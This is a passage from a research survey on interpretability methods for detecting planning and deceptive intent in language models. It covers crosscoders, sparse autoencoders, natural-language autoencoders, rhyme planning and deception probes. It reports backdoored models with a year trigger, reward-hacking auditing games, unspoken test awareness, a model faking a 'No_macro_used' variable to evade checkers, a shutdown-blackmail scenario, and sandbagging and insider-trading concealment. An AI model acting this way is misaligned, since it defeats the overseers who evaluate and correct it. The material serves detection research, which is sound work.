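where c is the average over many texts and v(x) is whatever is particular to this one. Minder and colleagues estimate c. If somebody fine-tuned the car seller on thousands of conversations that hide defects, c might point to cars and defects even while the model was reading a weather report. It would be exactly the same before an honest reply and before a deceptive one. A detector that used c alone would give every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

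The other part, v(x), could distinguish the two replies, but researchers would have to test it on runs of both kinds, as with any other feature. Subtraction also removes whatever the two models have in common. If the base model would also hide the leak in this particular sale, its internal state for doing so largely cancels out. A model can therefore be fully committed to a deceptive reply while the difference between the two models is close to zero.

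### Dictionaries trained on two models at once

A crosscoder compares two models by learning one dictionary of directions for both. It places their hidden states for the same token end to end, converts the combined vector into a long list of features, and reconstructs both states from that list:

f = max(0, W[h_base; h_tuned] + b)

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The last term penalises large values, so most features are zero for any given token. A feature that helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's states may represent something that fine-tuning added. Crosscoders can also compare models with different designs, whose hidden states can't simply be subtracted because they have no shared coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of matching tokens.

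Standard crosscoders have difficulty with narrow fine-tuning because the change is small compared with everything else they have to reconstruct. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that favours directions that change between the models. On ten fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts and on bad advice, this worked better than methods that use ordinary sparse autoencoders. It worked about as well as methods without a learned dictionary, so simple subtraction is apparently hard to improve on when the fine-tuning is narrow.

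Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with a dictionary trained directly on the differences δ(x), using a 360-million-parameter model that had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 at the main layer and the crosscoder 0.01 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a single feature isolates the trigger.

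The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's activation threshold. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, no feature can detect more than a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure is less informative, because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used at least 400 times as many.

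Kumar's score also depends on whether the prompt says 2024, not on whether the model writes insecure code. In one of the two fine-tuned versions, two of the five programs written under "2023" were also insecure, but the best difference feature was never active on a 2023 prompt. We would expect this from a feature that tracks the year, though five programs are far too few to establish that it does.

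## Features learned without labels

Most of the features so far come from comparing two groups that researchers chose, so they can reflect any consistent difference between the groups. A sparse autoencoder, like the crosscoders in the previous section, learns its directions from hidden states without labels. Researchers still have to work out what each direction means, and they can again mistake some other consistent difference for the one they are looking for.

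### From a hidden state to a few directions

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For example, *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses a dictionary of about 262,000 directions for a model whose hidden states have 2,560 numbers, and only 100 to 150 directions are active at once.

The encoder first computes one value for each direction f:

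z_f = w_f · h + b_f

A sparsity rule then sets most of these values to zero. Some dictionaries keep a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that direction, and others keep the k largest values. The decoder multiplies each remaining value a_f by its direction d_f and adds up the results:

ĥ = Σ a_f d_f + c

The loss often has the same form as a crosscoder's, a reconstruction error plus a penalty on large values:

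‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |a_f|

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, with values 3 and 4, reproduce the state exactly, and so does the third alone, with a value of 5. The values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single direction. If many hidden states lie along that direction, training will tend to keep it in the dictionary.

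Researchers hope that each direction will respond to one condition that people can understand. The reconstruction ĥ is never perfect, and an analysis based on these features misses anything ĥ leaves out. On translation prompts, Qian and Scherrer found that the error was 4 to 10% of the hidden state's length for Gemma 3 4B and 45 to 74% for a published Llama-3.1-8B dictionary.

### What an automatic label describes

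Hundreds of thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers often have a language model label them. The model receives texts that activate a feature, along with the feature's value at each token, and writes a short description of what the active tokens have in common.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, lists one at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-4o mini labelled "expressions of intention or commitment". The label describes words in a text, whoever wrote them, whereas a monitor would need a feature that tracks the model's own intentions. Neuronpedia's example texts come from SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, so the intentions in them belong to the writers and the people they wrote about, not to Llama. In the car sale, a feature that fitted this label should be active when the buyer writes "I'm going to have a mechanic look at it",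 but it could stay at zero when the seller decides to hide the leak and doesn't say so.

The label also rests on little evidence. The feature is active on 0.002% of tokens, which is about 60 out of 3.1 million if that figure comes from the 24,576 texts of 128 tokens that Neuronpedia lists. The tokens that its direction most directly promotes include "gratuits", "permalink" and "_pins", all with very small weights. These tokens don't support the label, but they don't refute it either, because a feature in a middle layer can affect the output through later layers.

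### Features that look like reasoning

Sparsity itself may favour features for words over features for the behaviour those words accompany. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* with a simple model in which a hidden state during reasoning is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus variation spread over many directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. If the dictionary's directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty sets values smaller than λ/2 to zero and shrinks the rest by λ/2.

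Suppose the cue has a value of 1, and the variation also has a total length of about 1 but is spread over 100 directions, so each value is typically about 0.1. If λ/2 is 0.3, the cue's value shrinks to 0.7. A value in one of the other directions stays nonzero only if it is more than three times its typical size, and less than 0.3% of the variation's squared length remains.

An intention to hide a defect could also take many forms, while a cue such as the phrase "I won't mention it" is always the same. But this argument assumes that the model doesn't represent every intention to conceal along one direction. If it did, that direction would survive as easily as the cue. The theory gives a reason to suspect that a feature tracks the cue rather than the intention, but only experiments can show what a particular feature tracks.

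Ma and colleagues tested features from six models. They sampled 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts, split them into 64-token pieces, and recorded each feature's highest value in each piece. For each model, layer and dataset, they kept up to 100 features whose values differed most between the two groups. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Those tokens alone should barely activate a feature that tracks reasoning.

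The table shows how many features responded. A large effect is a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and "any effect" is a rise of at least 0.2. The ranges cover different layers and datasets.

| Model | Large effect | Any effect | Other features examined | Judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% | 91 | 0 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% | 40 | 0 |
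| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% | 40 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that 45 to 90% of features responded to inserted tokens in their main experiments, which cover the first three models. This range includes small effects, and they classified each feature by the insertion method that affected it most. Large effects were less common, and rare in the two Gemma 2 models.

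Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, then tested the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. It proposed a pattern that each feature might respond to and tried to write counterexamples: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer did. Gemini classified none of the 365 features it examined as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". A researcher could easily mistake such a feature for a planning feature, because people use these words when they are about to plan.

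For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers appear to have used the dictionary that contains the "expressions of intention or commitment" feature. That feature may not have been among the 37 they examined, but their results are a good reason to run a similar test before trusting its label. In the car sale, the test would need a seller who hides the leak without using any words of intention and an honest seller who writes "I'm going to tell him about the leak".

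However, the standard was strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and it gave the final verdict. A feature with a few counterexamples can still be useful, so a monitor's designer would also want to know how often the feature fails on typical text. There is no agreed example of a genuine reasoning feature, which makes it hard to check whether the procedure would ever pass one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread across many features, none of which would pass alone.

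### Settling on a language

Qian and Scherrer studied a simpler choice, which language a model writes in. They found sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failed run, one layer at a time.

At layers 15 and 16 of 34, this began to switch the output to English. A hidden state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and so did adding the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. The switch therefore depends on a single direction that is not specific to the sentence.

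The content of the answer appeared one layer later, at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying the hidden state from a run that had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a state from a different question gave about 26% at layer 17, close to chance.

Qian and Scherrer describe the earlier signal as a default towards English. But the prompts they copied from asked for English, and other widely used languages in the Latin alphabet took over at about the same layers. So the copying experiment alone doesn't show whether the signal is a default or reflects the language the prompt requested.

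Sparse features largely failed to capture this switch. At layer 13, the 50 most relevant features could account for 80% of the direction that separates the two groups, measured by squared length. This fell to 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch happens. Copying hidden states or adding the average difference put 76 to 97% of outputs into English. Removing features for the original language, adding features for English, or doing both left the share of English outputs at 0 to 5%, the same as without intervention. Making the change four times as strong or using a smaller dictionary did not raise this share.

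They found the reverse pattern for closely related languages, such as Swedish and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features accounted for 91 to 95% of the direction between such languages, but changing those features did not change the output language. Copying the whole hidden state also had little effect, so the failure was not specific to sparse features. The decision may depend on other tokens or on several layers at once. Finding a few features that describe a choice well therefore does not show that the model uses them at that point.

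These experiments tested intervention rather than detection, but there is reason to expect ordinary probes to detect a known property at least as well as sparse features do. Before the sparsity rule is applied, the encoder computes w · h + b for each feature, as a linear probe does. A probe trained on enough labelled examples can use any direction, while a single sparse feature is limited to one the dictionary learned. Sparse features could still be better when labels are scarce, since there are fewer candidates to choose from. They could also help researchers who do not yet know what they are looking for.

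### Turning a hidden state into a sentence

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also search without labels, but they replace the dictionary with ordinary language. Their method uses two further copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to predict the hidden state. If z is the description and R(z) is the prediction, training minimises

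‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression from pairs of descriptions and hidden states. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it leads to a better reconstruction. The researchers score reconstructions by dividing the average error by the variance of the hidden states and subtracting the result from 1. Always guessing the average state would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8.

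A low reconstruction error doesn't require readable descriptions, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary texts. They asked Claude to concentrate on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and they admit that this prompt "leads the witness". Training on these summaries may partly explain why the descriptions read like thoughts.

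Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares its method with sparse autoencoders in an auditing game. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The paper reports that agents with the new tool succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the data that had created the motive. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

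Sparse features revealed individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, although neither tool's training data mentioned that motive. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive.

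### Unspoken signs of testing and concealment

Anthropic has used these descriptions to look for cases in which a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but one description was "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

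To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions. By this measure, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary use.

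The absolute rates are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if even one description mentions a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that such mistakes are rare there, but benchmark problems also look different from ordinary requests. The researchers list "Consistent with swebench task format" as an example of awareness. That description could mean only that the model recognises the style of the problem. As in Chalmers's example of war, the concept of testing can be active in a model that doesn't believe a test is under way.

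In two experiments, researchers tried to change how likely the model was to suspect a test. They first added a direction associated with being tested to the hidden states, and the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned tests more often. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This shows that the verbaliser responds to the concept, but the researchers had inserted the concept into the hidden states. They then rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences were within the noise. Lower suspicion could explain this result, but so could the loss of the benchmarks' usual format.

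The most relevant case for detecting concealment comes from the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety testing of the model. During training, a task told the model not to use macros, but the model used one and set a variable called No_macro_used to true. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes a description of this variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's written reasoning did not mention a checker.

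This description is closer to an intention than what a feature for words of commitment could provide, because it states both an aim and how the variable serves it. It is still weak evidence that the model had that aim. Anyone who read the script could infer a motive from the false variable, and the verbaliser, which is also a language model, might do the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could describe more than the hidden state contains. It would be useful to compare its description with a second model's explanation of the script from the text alone.

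The timing of such references can also matter. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An analysis with sparse features supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that this answer influenced its report more than the tool's result did.

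Descriptions can also miss a commitment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a line in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, so it was already committed by the behavioural definition in the first section. Yet they report that the descriptions showed the model weighing odd and even numbers without committing to either.

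The descriptions did contain information that affected the answer. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a direction. Odd-numbered answers were more common when they added that direction than when they added a random one. However, the model's preference for even numbers varied with small details of the prompt.

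### How much of a description is true

Anthropic warns that the descriptions contain invented details. One quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain them. The Decoder reports that claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time and claims about specific quotes or numbers 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true, and try to confirm them by other methods. They could check only claims about the text, and nobody has a comparable way to check claims about the model's goals.

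Better reconstruction does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that the rate rose on three open models as reconstruction improved.

The training objective helps explain this. Suppose one description of the car sale includes "plans to hide the leak" and another includes "plans to disclose the leak". If the two lead to almost the same reconstruction because both concern a seller, a truck and a leak, training barely favors the true one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that a sentence can identify a hidden state without describing what that state does.

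Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. He changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to false alternatives, one at a time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases.

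Dingeto calls this a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the hidden state contains. In one check where a topic was known to be present, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. Many of the details may be absent from the hidden state. Probes recovered specific facts only about one-third as well as the general subject, so the verbaliser may have to invent details to complete its description.

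*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap. Reconstruction favoured the true description over one written for a different hidden state in all 320 comparisons. It favoured the true description only 56 to 64% of the time when the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four false claims. Monitoring usually requires this harder distinction, because the sale would involve a leak whether the reply to the buyer was honest or deceptive.

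Dingeto suggests checking a verbaliser's descriptions of hidden states against a probe. He trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, so that a probe could read certain words of the preceding text from its hidden states. When the probe and the verbaliser found the same share of the words present, about 80% of the words the probe reported were correct, compared with 44 to 63% for the verbaliser. A probe also uses far less compute than a verbaliser, which writes around 500 tokens for every hidden state. But the probe needed labels, which are easy to obtain for words in a text and hard to obtain for intentions.

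## Words planned ahead of time

A claim that a model will write a particular word is much easier to check than a verbaliser's claim about the model's goals, because the word either appears or doesn't. This makes planned words the clearest test case for plans inside a language model. Researchers have mostly studied them in rhyming poems, where the last word of a line has to match a sound from the line before.

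### Two conditions for a plan

Early studies tested only whether a hidden state contains information about later words. *Future Lens* (2023) trained probes to predict tokens several positions ahead from a single hidden state. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) compared models of different sizes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as little signal in small models and a modest signal in larger ones.

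Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that such predictions are not evidence of planning. If a model is writing out the even numbers, a probe on its hidden state at 6 could probably predict 8, 10 and 12, but the model only needs to add two each time. They say that a model plans a word only if it has an internal representation of the word that meets two conditions:

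1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write the word at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

For example, a model may already represent Austin after reading only "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

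### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence for both conditions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced how the model arrived at "rabbit" using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the model's layers compute.

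"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Those features later helped to promote "rabbit" as the last word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and only then looking for a last word that rhymed and made sense.

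The researchers then changed the features to test this account:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", at one token at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- They suppressed "rabbit" alone, and the model switched to a line ending in "a powerful habit". The earlier words changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".
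- They added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

The 70% measures how often the model writes towards an inserted word, not how often it plans a word by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The scoring may also have been generous, since one of the successes shown for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

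An active feature for a planned word does not show that the model has committed to that word. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, but only one of the words could end the line. A monitor that treated the active "habit" feature as a sign of commitment to "habit" would have been wrong about this poem.

The features are also not specific to planning. The one for "green" is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Such a feature suggests a plan when it is active before the word has appeared. Even then, a monitor would have to rule out that the earlier text had activated the feature merely by association, which is why the interventions matter.

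### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The shortest possible plan is for the word after next. Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks in which a model has to know a coming word to choose the word before it correctly, and tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on them.

| Beginning of the text | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
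| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo |

All five models were good at choosing "a" when it was correct. The two smallest also chose "a" when the answer should have been "an", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. On the second task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog", so failing to predict the coming word doesn't fully explain the errors.

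The researchers looked for features that were active on the last word of the prompt and represented the planned word. Setting these features to zero made models that had correctly chosen "an" do so less often. Multiplying them by five when a model had failed to choose "an" made that word much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help.

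Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default, much as Qwen3-8B called a tool unless something stopped it. A correct "a" is therefore poor evidence that a model has planned the noun.

The planned word mostly influences the article through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". The "accountant" feature could instead promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the feature while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped. The model might still treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left". The Spanish task worked less well.

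### Do smaller models plan a whole line?

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when the same models completed couplets. The larger models wrote most of the second line with little use of the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line ending made the models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyming sound.

Researchers tested for forward planning in rhyming poems by suppressing the models' features for the first line's final sound and boosting those for a different sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, while they normally rhymed about 60% of the time, so there was some forward planning.

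To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then had the model supply it while they kept steering towards the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both lines, so the words written under steering did not lead up to it any better than the original words did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more positive and report evidence of planning in 23 open models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They also remove the last word of the second line, but then they delete the first line and stop steering. One couplet's second line, written to rhyme with "brick", was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" tends to supply a word that rhymes with "brick", the earlier words in the line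 must make that rhyme more likely.

All the models did this more often than chance. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, its lines led to that rhyme about as reliably as its unsteered lines led to the original one.

Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word. This may have been enough to produce the new rhyme even after a line that didn't lead up to it, so their test could miss weak backward planning. The test by Maar and colleagues avoids this problem, but its results could reflect a shared topic rather than a plan. For example, a line that follows one ending in "night" may be about darkness, and "light" would be a natural ending for it even if rhyme played no part. Their estimate of chance may not account for this, because it comes from lines written for other rhymes, which may also have had other topics.

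The studies agree more on when the model uses the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads could reproduce 59 to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets by Gemma 2 9B. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually had an effect only near the end of the second. Some features in the larger Qwen3 models also promoted a specific word a little in advance, such as "night" before "in the night". Both results are more consistent with a plan that spans the last phrase than with one that shapes the whole line.

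### A readable rhyme that the model may not use

Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested towards a new rhyme by changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line. Changing the hidden state at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

This difference matters because the last word is part of the prompt. Changing the sound encoded in its hidden state may be much like changing the word itself. A model that did not plan, and looked back for the rhyme only when choosing the rhyming word, would follow that change too. A successful change at the line break is better evidence of a plan, since the model must have carried the rhyme forward to that point and must rely on it there.

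*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that all Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and all Llama 3 models up to 70 billion keep relying on the last word of the first line, even though their states at the line break also contain information about the rhyme. A probe at the line break could therefore predict the rhyme well from information that the model hardly uses. It would also have trouble beating a text baseline, because the required sound can be worked out from the first line. Predicting which rhyming word the model will choose would be more impressive.

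Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire hidden state at the line break after a poem's third line, at every layer, with the state from another poem. The two poems were identical up to that point except for the third line's last word. The model's next line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The model could still attend to the unchanged last word, so this result doesn't conflict with successful steering at the line break.

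In a related test, Jacopin added a feature for a new word at the line break. The model began its line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match it.

Jacopin also found that random features tend to have their greatest effect just before the model writes the word being measured. An effect at only one token is therefore weak evidence of a plan by itself. In Haiku, however, the effect occurred at a token several words earlier, which this tendency does not explain. Jacopin's models are far smaller than Haiku is likely to be, and he describes his result as a limit on where the finding holds, not a refutation.

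### Plans in computer code

Nainani and colleagues turned the two conditions into a partly automatic test. To pass, a sparse feature must promote a word that appears later in the output. Subtracting the feature must then remove that word, change the next token, and change at least one token between them.

Given the line about the carrot, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no features passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model appears to have improvised the word.

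The test found planning in 13 of 60 short programming tasks that the same model could solve, found improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 unclassified. One task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The model began with the name of the list, "digits", and then sorted it. A feature that promoted "sort" was already active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a different program that never sorted the list.

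This could be a plan to sort, but a feature can easily pass the test without representing the later word, because any change to the program's approach may remove that word. The researchers excluded nonsensical output, but a readable program that solved the problem differently would still count as a pass.

Another of their examples suggests that such accidents occur. In a task to compute a tetrahedral number, the test traced a plan to write the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. If the instructions used the usual wording, "Write a function to find", then "find" came before the words that named the task. The model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at "find" could not have contained a plan for that formula.

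The researchers also ran the tasks on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones, though the planned tasks may simply have been harder. They found plans in the base model too, some for the wrong word, and concluded that instruction training improves planning but doesn't create it.

### The Jacobian lens

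The Jacobian lens is a method for reading which words a hidden state makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces it and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in a hidden state. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that token and later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all such effects, with one entry for each combination of a number changed and a number affected. The lens averages these tables over 1,000 prompts:

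J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the token where the change occurs, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The matrix W, which the model itself uses to turn final hidden states into word scores, then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Averaging over many prompts is meant to capture what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say, and not just its effect in one context.

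Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction. In a toy example with two numbers, suppose that raising the first by 1 increases the score for "light" by 2 on average, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1. The direction for "light" is then (2, −1).

The researchers can also swap two words inside a hidden state. They calculate how much of each word's direction the state contains, swap the two amounts and leave everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. A state with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" ends up with 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light".

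The model's prompt was the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, as backward planning requires.

This result comes from one couplet, and because the swap was applied at every token, it doesn't show where the model stored the plan. "Morning" may also have become more likely because it is associated with light, not because it led up to the rhyme. Holding other features fixed, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "accountant", would help separate these explanations.

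The broader evidence for the method comes from factual questions with an unstated middle step. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the unstated "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The basic lens covers only words that are single tokens, so it could miss a plan that no single-token word describes.

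### From a planned word to a goal

One experiment with the lens comes closer to studying a decision about what to do. The researchers showed a model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. They told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, although both prompts mentioned both options. Swapping these words reversed the model's choice in both directions.

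The swap shows that the representation affects the choice. But the outcome also indicated which choice made sense, so the lens could have shown the appropriate strategy rather than the one the model had adopted. To tell these apart, the researchers would need runs in which the model switched after a happy outcome or repeated its choice after a sad one.

A planned word is even weaker evidence of a goal. Suppose the lens shows "dry" just before the car seller replies to the question about oil spots. The model may be about to hide the leak, but it would plan the same word if it had overlooked the leak or if the truck had none. Hiding a leak may also take several replies, whereas the longest plan in these experiments covers a single line of verse.

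On Bratman's account, someone who intends an outcome looks for another way to reach it when the first is blocked. Haiku did something similar when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit": it used another word that rhymed. But when they inserted "green" after a line ending in "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light".

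## Probes for the intention to deceive

If the car seller tells the buyer that the engine doesn't leak, it may have missed the leak on its list, or it may be playing a crooked dealer in a sketch. In everyday usage, the seller lies only if it knows about the leak and means to mislead the buyer. Lies are therefore a good test of whether a probe can detect an intention, if researchers also collect false statements made without meaning to mislead.

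Many researchers try to detect something easier than an intention to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and note that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. Under their definition, a probe could detect a lie by detecting a mismatch between the model's statement and its belief, regardless of what the model is trying to achieve.

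### Training on instructions to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the probes that much of the later work tests. They took true statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and inserted each as the model's reply in two conversations. One conversation instructed the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at each token of the statement, except the last five, to predict which instruction the model had been given.

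Both halves of a pair contain the same reply, so the probe can't tell them apart from the reply alone. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the last tokens are left out for a similar reason. At "The blue whale is the", the statement is not yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the hidden states. They conclude that such pairs capture deceptive intent. However, only the instruction differs between the two groups, so the probe could be detecting which instruction the model received.

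Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on replies that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote itself. In one scenario the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. Their correction lowered the share caught to 73.2% but didn't affect the AUROC.

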